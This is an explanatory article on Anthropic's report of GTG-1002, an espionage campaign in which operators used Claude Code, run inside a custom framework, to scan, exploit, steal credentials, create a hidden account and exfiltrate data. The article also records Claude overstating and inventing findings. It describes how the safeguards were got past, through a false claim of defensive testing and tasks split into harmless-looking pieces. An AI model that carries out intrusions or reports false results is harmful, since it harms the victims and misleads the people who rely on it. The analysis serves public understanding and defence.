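# Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by AI

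## What did Anthropic say happened, and how did it find and stop the campaign?

GTG-1002 is the name that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave to a group of hackers. Anthropic accused the group of running an espionage campaign in September 2025 in which Claude did most of the hands-on work. It made the accusation public on 13 November 2025 and blamed the Chinese state. It said the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a handful of them. "GTG" stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for people it catches abusing AI, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The *GTG-1002* entry in Malpedia, a public catalogue of hacking groups and malware, lists no other name for the group.

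Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. In November the company published a thirteen-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter announcement under the same title (Anthropic, 2025). On 17 December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies what its models could do if misused, testified under oath before two House subcommittees. The transcript and his written statement are in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham gave more detail than the November report on how Anthropic detected the campaign, and far more on why it blamed China.

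### The tools, and the people who watch for misuse

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, using a tool and then choosing its next action based on the result, with a person stepping in only occasionally. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent product for programmers, lets Claude write and run code and work through long tasks on a computer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data, such as a web browser, a database or a network scanner. Programmers and the security professionals who test networks for weaknesses use all of these every day for legitimate work.

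A threat intelligence team investigates who is attacking or misusing a company's systems, and how. Anthropic's team, led at the time by Jacob Klein, focuses on customers, or people posing as customers, who misuse Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. The team could study what the operators asked for and what Claude did in response, but it could see little of what they did with other software, or later from inside a victim's network.

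### The campaign as Anthropic described it

The operators wrapped Claude Code in software that assigned tasks, tracked progress and collected the results. Anthropic calls this software an attack framework. After an operator entered a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. If an operator approved, Claude exploited the weaknesses, gathered passwords and other credentials, used them to reach more machines on the same network, and extracted data, which it sorted by likely intelligence value. It also kept written records so that one operator could continue another's work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

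The group used Claude through accounts, as any customer would, to attack other people's systems, and did not break into Anthropic itself. This confused at least one member of Congress, Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas, who asked whether the attackers might still be "sleeping inside the program". Graham answered that Anthropic itself had not been infiltrated, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript.

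Anthropic had already reported AI-assisted intrusions in an August 2025 collection of misuse cases (Anthropic, 2025). In the best known case, which it nicknamed "vibe hacking", the intruder got in through compromised VPNs (the encrypted connections staff use to reach an office network from outside) and then used Claude inside the network, but people directed the operation throughout. In GTG-1002, by Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and then did little until there was something to approve. Anthropic called the new case an escalation because people were involved much less often even though the attack was larger.

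The targets included major technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name them. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham described them as belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", which suggests that the government targets were not American.

Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated a handful of successful intrusions", and that the high-value targets Claude had got into included major technology corporations and government agencies. VentureBeat, which interviewed Klein, reported that four organisations were breached, and other press accounts said up to four. Four would be about 13 percent of the thirty targets. Validation mattered because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so a count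 taken from its own output would have been too high. Anthropic did not explain how it validated the intrusions, or whether the victims confirmed them.

### From the first alert to the bans

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. According to Graham's written statement, this was within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", so the first confirmed attacks date from about the start of the month. The operators may well have been setting up or practising before that. Anthropic investigated for ten days and published its report about seven weeks later, on 13 November. The next day it corrected its announcement, which had said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

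(Malpedia's entry gives the campaign a length of eighteen months and a focus on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report, and the first is very hard to fit to Anthropic's dates.)

In its November report, Anthropic said little about how it noticed the campaign, only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The New York Times, in an article republished as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it became aware of the campaign. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic monitors the use of its models with several automated systems. Some are classifiers, programs trained to score activity for signs of misuse such as hacking, and others are YARA rules, a format malware analysts use to describe telltale patterns so that software can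 search for them. He said one of these systems raised an alert and people began investigating at once, but he did not say which system it was or what had triggered it.

Over the next ten days, the investigators worked out how far the operation reached and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic wrote that its team used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data. The company coordinated with the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which leaves unclear whether it notified all thirty. It also collected technical traces of the attacks, which it did not publish, and took steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers with which it has information-sharing agreements.

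The notifications probably helped the victims more than the bans did. A ban stops the operators from using Claude, but it doesn't disable stolen passwords or hidden accounts they have already created on a victim's server. Anthropic reported evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use after the first round of collection. If so, part of the operation could have continued without Claude, where Anthropic could not see it. Only the victims could remove that access, and they needed to know about it to do so.

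Anthropic then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks early, and started work on better ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. It has given no figures for how much faster these changes would catch a similar campaign.

### Why did it take two weeks?

At the December hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island asked Graham why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to detect the attack and how it would do so faster next time. Graham said that Anthropic "ultimately did detect and disrupt the attack". He attributed the delay to a well-resourced effort to get around the safeguards, in which the operators had disguised the origin and purpose of their activity.

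That explains the difficulty but does not really answer the second half of the question. Magaziner was not satisfied either, and said that asking a model to find vulnerabilities ought to trigger an instant flag. But defenders make the same request all the time, because they have to find the holes in a network before they can fix them. If every such request raised an alert, most alerts would be about security staff doing their jobs. Graham called this one of the key issues in cybersecurity. A useful alert has to be based on a pattern across many requests, which takes time to build up.

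Still, two weeks is a long time at the speed Anthropic described. In the report's worked examples, Claude takes one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to empty a database. A group working at that pace could make many attempts before anyone looked. Luttrell raised the same worry when he asked whether a human or software had found the attack. Graham said both had, with software raising the alarm and people taking over from there. When Luttrell asked what happens once attacks no longer involve humans, Graham said he was enormously optimistic about using AI for defence, though this was more a hope about future systems than a description of the ones Anthropic had in September.

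### The case for blaming China

In November Anthropic said that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but gave no evidence for this in either its full report or its announcement. The report states the attribution as fact, while the announcement says the company assessed it "with high confidence". SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, noted the lack of evidence at the time and added that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the claim.

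"High confidence" has a fairly settled meaning in threat intelligence. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, the security company Sophos' guide to its own usage, follows the scale published by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. On that scale, the phrase generally means a sound argument built on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps. Anthropic has not said which scale it uses. It could see only what happened on Claude, so it would have needed information from elsewhere to meet the Sophos definition. It may have had some, since it was in touch with the authorities during the investigation, but it has never said what they contributed.

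Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security was the first public account of the evidence. He began with the network that the operators used to conceal their connections to Claude, which he said had yielded technical evidence pointing to China. This could be his strongest evidence. If Anthropic recognised servers that investigators had already tied to a known Chinese group, the attribution would rest on substantial earlier work, but Graham did not say that it had. Chinese state groups do use such networks. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several allied countries issued a warning about them, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). The agencies also called the networks cheap and deniable, and Google has said that they complicate attribution, according to California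 Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*. The use of a concealment network therefore shows only that the operators wanted to hide, and the technical details needed to identify them remain private.

Graham also testified that the targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders cannot check this without the targets' names. The published categories would interest many intelligence services and some criminals. A complete list might be much stronger evidence, for instance if it included organisations that matter a great deal to Beijing and very little to anyone else. Even a complete list would show only who wanted the information, not whether a government unit or a hired contractor collected it.

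The operators also kept to the Chinese workday, took lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese national holidays. These pauses presumably reflect the schedules of the people instructing the AI and approving its work. The hours alone identify only a time zone, which China shares with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, among others. The holidays narrow the possibilities considerably, although operators elsewhere could fake that pattern if they were willing to lose working time consistently.

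The holidays are also hard to reconcile with the campaign's dates. China had no public holiday between the Dragon Boat Festival, which ended on 2 June 2025, and National Day on 1 October. The confirmed attacks began around the start of September, and Anthropic's ten days of bans would have ended before the end of that month. Either Anthropic was drawing on account activity from well before or after the campaign it described, or the timeline was less exact than it sounds. Graham did not say which holidays he meant, and nobody at the hearing asked.

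Together, this evidence makes it likely that the operators were working from China. The claim of state sponsorship rests mostly on the network and the target list, the two parts of the evidence that outsiders cannot examine. The November report called the group "Chinese state-sponsored", but Graham was more specific, telling Congress that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored it. The evidence he listed would not distinguish the party from a ministry, or either from a private firm working under contract.

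Anthropic's wording has since softened. In September 2026 it called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", though this may only be house style, since the same report uses "suspected" for state-backed groups in general. More importantly, Anthropic's investigators now say that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what used to take a well-funded team. By that reasoning, the sophistication and resources Graham stressed to Congress should be weaker evidence of who was behind GTG-1002 than they seemed at the time.

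### China's reply, and the silence of other governments

On 14 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian told reporters that he did not know the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star. The complaint about evidence was fair on that date, but his response is little evidence against the accusation, because the ministry responds in much the same way when the evidence is extensive. Ten weeks earlier, another spokesperson was asked about a detailed advisory from several governments on the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign. That spokesperson also said that China always opposes hacking, and complained of politically motivated disinformation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025).

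As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly confirmed Anthropic's attribution. Members of Congress treated it as established at the hearing, but they were relying on Anthropic.

In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave an example of hackers using an AI tool when she presented the intelligence community's annual threat assessment to the Senate. The example was a data-extortion case from August 2025 whose victims included health services and religious institutions, which sounds like the vibe hacking case and nothing like GTG-1002. It is easy to mistake for a confirmation of GTG-1002 because Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the operation as "China-run". Gabbard named no country for it and did not mention GTG-1002 in the text she delivered to the House the next day, *DNI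 Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026).

The omission of any single campaign is weak evidence that the agencies doubted it, because a review in The National Interest (2026) faulted the written assessment for hedging on specific ongoing cyber operations. Governments do sometimes publish detailed accounts of Chinese hackers. In August 2026 the FBI, NSA and CNMF in the US issued a 36-page advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). No comparable government document on GTG-1002 is known. Anthropic says it coordinated with the authorities in September 2025, so some officials have presumably seen more of the evidence than the public has, but they have not said what they think of it.

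## How much of the work did Claude do, and what does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

The full report from Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, and the balance between Claude and its operators varied from one to the next:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude that it was helping with a defensive security test |
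| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each | Set the direction |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, reported the results | Read the report and decided whether to break in |
| 4. Using stolen credentials | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened, moved between machines | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
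| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data, sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| 6. Writing up | Kept records of the whole attack | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

### The approval points

At an approval point, an operator had to review Claude's results and authorise the next stage. The report names three: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials to reach other machines, and deciding what data to take and keep. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". That presumably means per target, since six decisions would be too few to direct thirty attacks. If every attack had run to the end, the total would have been 120 to 180 decisions. Most attacks failed, so the real number was probably much lower.

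In the report's example of a database theft, Claude created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the data before anyone reviewed its work. The operator then gave the last approval, for the "final exfiltration targets", and may mostly have been deciding which data to keep.

Many of the human messages were very short. Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue" as examples, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). In a longer version of the quotation in Technology Magazine (2026), an operator tells Claude that something doesn't look right and asks whether it is sure. The operator there is checking Claude's work more than giving approval, and Anthropic has not said whether such exchanges count towards the four to six decision points.

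### The human work behind the button

Klein said more about the human work in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hardest part of the system was building the attack framework, which people did. They also had to set up servers and connect Claude to the hacking tools, which takes programming skill and planning. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, likewise concludes that Claude Code could not have run such an operation without this custom software.

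Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Claude then listed the systems it had found and waited for a person to review the list before testing them for weaknesses. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work. Klein called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic", though he considered it the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen.

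Anthropic cited the operators' working hours as evidence that they were in China, but the hours are also evidence about Claude's autonomy. Klein said the usage logs showed a group that mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. If those logs cover everything Claude did, and not just the times when people were typing, then Claude mostly stopped when its operators stopped work. A system that needed very little supervision could have worked through the night, though the operators may have chosen not to let it.

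### What is it 80 to 90 percent of?

Anthropic has used the same range for several different quantities. Its full report says Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations", meaning the hands-on steps of the attacks, but also puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which ought to include planning and building the framework. In the announcement, the figure is 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". In December, Graham applied it to "campaign tasks" in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and to the work "that previously required humans to do" in his spoken testimony.

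Other organisations have described what the figure measures in their own ways. IAPS applied the 80 to 90 percent to "the offensive operation", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applied it to "the effort involved in an intrusion".

These quantities could differ a lot. A group could automate 90 percent of the tactical steps while its programmers and analysts still did most of the total work. The claim about "tactical operations" is the easiest to defend because it leaves out work that Anthropic could not see.

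The report says Anthropic based the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". Anthropic published no other details of its method, such as what it counted or how it classified a step that Claude performed and a person then corrected. Its data would also miss any work the operators did outside Claude, which would make Claude's share look larger.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is probably not a simple count of requests. Claude made thousands of requests and the operators sent a few short messages per target, so by that count the human share would likely be closer to 1 percent than 10.

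Counting tasks comes closer to the published range. The report gives two examples, one with five numbered tasks for Claude and the other with nine. In both, an operator reviews the results and approves the next move. If reviewing and approving count as one task, the human share is 17 percent in the first example and 10 percent in the second, which fits the 80 to 90 percent reported for Claude. If they count as two, the human shares are 29 and 18 percent. Anthropic may not have counted this way, but any count of tasks depends on how finely they are divided.

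According to the report, Claude broke the attacks into small tasks, while the framework tracked progress and managed the transitions between phases. Some of what Anthropic counts as the AI's work may therefore have been done by ordinary software following rules that the operators wrote.

### Hours for Claude, minutes for the operator

In the two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. On the database theft, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes.

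In each example, the human share of the combined time ranges from about 1 to 14 percent. It is smallest when a quick review is paired with a long run. Two minutes of review against a four-hour run is 0.8 percent, and five minutes against six hours is 1.4 percent. The share is largest when a slow review is paired with a short run, reaching 14 percent for both 10 minutes against one hour and 20 minutes against two hours. Pairing short reviews with short runs and long reviews with long runs gives 3 to 5 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people.

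The figures are compatible because time and effort are different measures. Claude's hours include waiting for tools to finish, and an operator can make the most important decision of the attack in two minutes. The times are better evidence of how many attacks one person can supervise. Even in the least favourable case, with 10 minutes of review for each hour of Claude's work, an operator could keep about six attacks going at once. That largely explains how a small group could target thirty organisations.

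The times don't include choosing targets or building the framework, and they may also leave out much of the time operators spent checking Claude's findings. Anthropic could see when Claude delivered its findings and when an operator replied, but it could not see an operator trying a password in another window.

Counting the time people spent building the framework could substantially lower Claude's share of the work. Nobody outside the group knows how long it took to build, but suppose it took two programmers a month, or about 320 hours. Spread over thirty targets, that is nearly eleven hours per target, more than the three to ten hours Claude would need for both worked examples combined. On these invented numbers, people supplied more than half of the hours. The next thirty targets would take far less human time because the framework would already exist, which is a good reason to worry about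 this kind of automation even if 80 to 90 percent is too high for the first campaign.

### One operator and a team of ten

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, by Anthropic's preliminary estimate, Claude let the group do the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. Klein had similarly told CyberScoop that this sort of work would take about ten people.

The estimate probably isn't independent support for the percentage. Graham gave the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example of what he meant by the estimate, and the arithmetic is nearly the same. If one person supplies 10 percent of the labour, the whole job needs ten people, which corresponds to the 90 percent at the top of Anthropic's range. If that person supplies 20 percent, the job needs five.

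The comparison also depends on who the ten people are. Experienced hackers already automate much of their work with scripts and scanners, so ten of them would get much more done than ten people typing commands by hand. Anthropic did not say which kind of team it had in mind, or how long that team would have taken.

Still, comparing what the group did with what it could have done without Claude is more useful than measuring Claude's share of the work. Anthropic calls the difference uplift and tries to assess it by speed, scale and depth in its September 2026 report. A group that hands 30 percent of its tasks to an AI might gain more than one that hands over 90 percent, if the 30 percent had been holding it back and older tools would have done the 90 percent almost as well.

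### Thousands of requests, but not per second

On 14 November, Anthropic corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. Three requests per second is 10,800 an hour, while a thousand per second is 3.6 million. Technology Magazine was still printing the wrong figure in January 2026.

Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to sustain by typing, so software must have been sending the requests. Anthropic goes further and says the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance", but the tempo doesn't show how well Claude was choosing the requests or how much of the choosing the framework had already done.

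The rate is also unremarkable for software. Graham testified that the operators used many accounts, each with separate instances of Claude working on parts of the attacks. Twenty instances each making one request every five seconds would together make four requests per second. An ordinary network scanner, which needs no AI, can go much faster. Dead ends and repeated attempts also add to the count, so a model can make many requests while making little progress.

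The report's other evidence for autonomy is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic concluded from this that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. That is plausible, but a model summarising long documents for a human reader would produce the same imbalance.

### The limits Anthropic reported

Claude did not report its results reliably. According to Anthropic, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported false successes, claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. These are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Anthropic has not published an error rate, and its descriptions of how often Claude hallucinated vary. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the hallucinations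 were frequent, while the announcement said Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials".

The errors slowed the operators down, because they couldn't tell a false success from a real one without checking it. Graham said they had to validate all of Claude's claimed results. That is hard to reconcile with reviews of 2 to 10 minutes, unless most of the checks were easy or happened where Anthropic couldn't see them. The errors may also have inflated Claude's share of the work, because an hour spent pursuing a worthless credential still adds to the request volumes and tempo that Anthropic used for its estimate.

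The second limit was the need for human approval. Graham said the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at various decision points. We can't tell from this whether Claude could have continued alone, because the operators built the approvals into their framework. Spies have good reasons to want a person to approve a break-in, since a clumsy one can alert the victim. Either way, the campaign was not fully automated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited Anthropic's figure but said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world.

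The campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, and they wrote their own code mainly to connect those tools to Claude. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace described the AI to SecureWorld as "a smart coordinator for standard offensive tools".

Later work by Anthropic supports this description. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. The median was 16, but several actors whom Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out for how it got Claude to chain the techniques together inside real networks. Only 54 of the 832 actors used Claude to move from one machine to another within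 a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The score includes Anthropic's own judgement of how much Claude contributed, so it is weaker confirmation of that judgement than it looks.

The lack of new techniques has not held attackers back much since. Anthropic found no new techniques in the intrusions covered by its September 2026 report, but the operating model first seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of actor the company investigated (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). Some breaches took two to three hours, and individual operators were handling dozens of victims at once.

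## Why did security researchers doubt the report, and which doubts hold up?

The criticism started within a day. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in Britain, wrote on LinkedIn on 14 November that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Others called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

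The critics' main objections were that nobody could check the report, that it described nothing new, that AI models don't work this well, and that the whole thing was marketing. These need separate answers, since a company might, for instance, publish an accurate report because it makes good marketing.

### Nobody outside could check it

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore had no way to tell whether the campaign had hit them too.

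The report also left out details. It mentioned network scanners and password crackers but named none, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. In the same article, a security specialist who goes by djnn complained that the report lacked the usual dates, addresses and advice for defenders. "Kostas T", a consultant, scored it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

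Other companies had published more detail. In October 2025, the security company Volexity included indicators of compromise when it described a suspected Chinese group that used language models in its operations.

Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately. Jacob Klein told CyberScoop in November that Anthropic had given them to technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. Graham said much the same under oath in December. Neither explained why the public could not have them too. One possible reason is that publishing indicators tells attackers which of their servers investigators have found. That risk is real, but it was smaller after Anthropic had banned the accounts and announced the campaign.

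Private sharing may have protected the partners and their customers, but it did little for any other organisation that the group had attacked without Anthropic noticing. It also gave the public no independent assessment of Anthropic's claims, since none of the recipients appears to have said what it found.

Some public indicators would have helped more than others. The fingerprint of a popular open-source scanner would have been nearly useless, because it would match the laptop of every security tester who uses that scanner. The addresses of the group's own servers would have been much more useful, because victims could have searched for them and researchers could have compared them with servers they had already tied to Chinese groups. Even server addresses become less useful as attackers move to new servers.

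Indicators would not have settled how autonomous the attacks were, however. A victim's records can show which server a request came from, but not whether Claude, a script or a person decided to send it. To judge that, outsiders would need details like the prompts, code samples and failures that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for. Easterly credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but noted that nobody outside knew how often humans had to intervene or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

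Indicators may also become weaker evidence of who is behind an attack. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that different groups that adopt AI agents with the same capabilities may start to leave similar traces.

If Beaumont was right that existing detection systems would catch the open-source tools, the lack of indicators did limited harm to defenders, because most organisations were already as protected as a list of indicators would have made them. It did more harm to anyone trying to check Anthropic's claims.

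This objection holds up best of the four. Anthropic has since moved towards the critics' position. Its September 2026 report includes sections of indicators, such as attackers' network addresses, for several cases, but Anthropic has not published such a section for GTG-1002.

### The techniques were old

Beaumont wrote that "the threat actors aren't inventing something new here," as quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Other researchers cited in that article said that AI agents were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is probably the best known of those tools. It has a large library of ready-made attacks that a user can aim at a target and script to run in sequence.

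Others had also put AI models in charge of such tools before. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* pointed to HexStrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, although it still needs a lot of human expertise. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had used ChatGPT in a similar framework to automate much of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop.

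Anthropic conceded that the techniques were old. Even the custom attack code that Claude wrote in one of the report's examples exploited server-side request forgery, according to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. This well-known type of flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Anthropic claimed that the new elements were the scale and the way Claude joined the steps together.

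The comparison with Metasploit misses part of that claim. A script can run a long series of attacks, but somebody has to decide in advance what it should do with each result. In Anthropic's account, Claude read the output of one tool, chose the next, and later searched unfamiliar databases for anything worth stealing. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but found it worrying that the AI had largely orchestrated them.

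Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Her claim seems right for mapping and scanning a network, which security teams automated long ago. It is less convincing for judging the intelligence value of stolen documents, which used to require a person to read them.

Anthropic has since argued that the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an AI agent running an attack from one stage to the next. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it is a fair criticism of the method, because a list of techniques will make a campaign look ordinary if the only unusual thing about it was how the attackers combined them.

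Murray suggested that Claude's hallucinations might explain why so few of the thirty or so attempts succeeded. That may be right, but nobody has published a success rate for human hackers against similar targets, so it is hard to say how poor the result was. Spies also don't need most of their attempts to succeed. If an operator spends only a few minutes reviewing each one, a handful of successes against governments and major technology companies could be well worth the effort. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against Claude's skill than against the claim about scale.

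The objection is right about the techniques, and it was useful to defenders in 2025, who could protect themselves from much of this with measures they already knew. But existing detection may no longer be enough. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described GTG-20006, a group it linked to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products were catching its malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until it got through.

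### Could a 2025 model do this?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", a remark quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asked why these attackers got what they wanted from the models 90 percent of the time when everybody else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

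The 90 percent, though, was an estimate of Claude's share of the work, not of how often it did what the attackers wanted. Anthropic also reported many hallucinations. Still, Tentler reasonably doubted whether Claude would agree to help with hacking, and whether it was good enough to be much use if it did.

The best test of both is a study from December 2025. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) set AI agents against ten paid professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model assigns tasks to others and the system checks their findings before submitting them. They scored each participant's findings on how serious the vulnerabilities were and how much skill it took to find and exploit them.

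Claude Code refused the task and found nothing. Murray had a similar experience when he asked it for a hacking program. But the better of ARTEMIS's two versions received the same instructions as Claude Code, used the same Claude model for most of the hands-on work, and never refused. Lin and colleagues concluded that the software and prompts around the model had got past the refusals.

This largely answers Tentler's first doubt. An ordinary user who asks Claude Code to hack something may well get a refusal, while a group that has its own framework, claims to be doing defensive testing and splits the work into harmless-looking tasks gets cooperation. The study isn't an exact match for the campaign, because GTG-1002 was still using Claude Code, the product that refused in the study.

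The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version came seventh of fifteen, and only about 55 percent of its findings were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

One of the errors closely resembled what Anthropic had described. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server had returned a code that normally means success. The logins had failed, and the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately. Claude's false claims about working credentials in GTG-1002 could easily have come from similar mistakes, and such mistakes did not stop ARTEMIS from outperforming most of the professionals.

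The study's task was easier than espionage in important ways. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Every participant had a student account on the network from the start, and all ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability, so there was clearly a lot to find. Ten people is also too few for firm statistical conclusions. The study's main advantage is that it used models from the right period, all on sale before September 2025.

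By 2026, many more cases had been reported. In one intrusion described in Anthropic's September report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies. The intrusion took about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all the work. Another actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies, as many targets as GTG-1002 had, in about four days. A lone French-speaking hacktivist worked with Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and successfully used it on at least four sites.

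All of these cases come from Anthropic, so anyone who distrusted the 2025 report has little reason to trust them more. Some have a little outside support. For example, Anthropic noted that Microsoft had published its own report on the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report helps show that the attacks happened, but it doesn't confirm what Claude did in them.

Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified alongside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Google had also found hackers using malware that calls on a language model while it runs. *Synthetic APTs* cites a later Google report of the first documented exploit that attackers had developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw. Both findings are evidence that hackers were putting models to serious use, but neither is a case of a model running a whole intrusion.

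The abilities of later models make the 2025 account more plausible but do not verify it. Models improved a great deal between September 2025 and August 2026, so a successful intrusion in the summer of 2026 shows little about what Claude could do a year earlier. The Stanford study is better evidence of that, but it can show only that such a campaign was possible. Tentler's disbelief looks wrong as a general view of what models could do, but it was a sensible reason to ask Anthropic for its logs.

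### Why would Chinese spies use Claude?

Some critics found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. A security researcher called The Grugq asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house, where no American company could watch. She concluded that they "did want to be seen", perhaps to send Washington a message.

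Graham's simpler explanation to Congress was that American models were the best available. The operators also lost fairly little by being caught, since they kept whatever they had already stolen. If they wanted publicity, it is hard to see why they worked so hard to disguise their connections and spread the work across many accounts.

The attackers' choice of Claude is weak evidence against Anthropic's story, because others have also chosen American models. OpenAI had reported suspected China-linked hackers using its models in October 2025, according to The Stack. In 2026, well after the publicity about GTG-1002, Anthropic caught Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, using Claude to search for vulnerabilities around the clock.

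### Was it marketing?

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". He accepted that AI was "a super boost" for people in his field, but thought Anthropic was making it sound like something out of science fiction.

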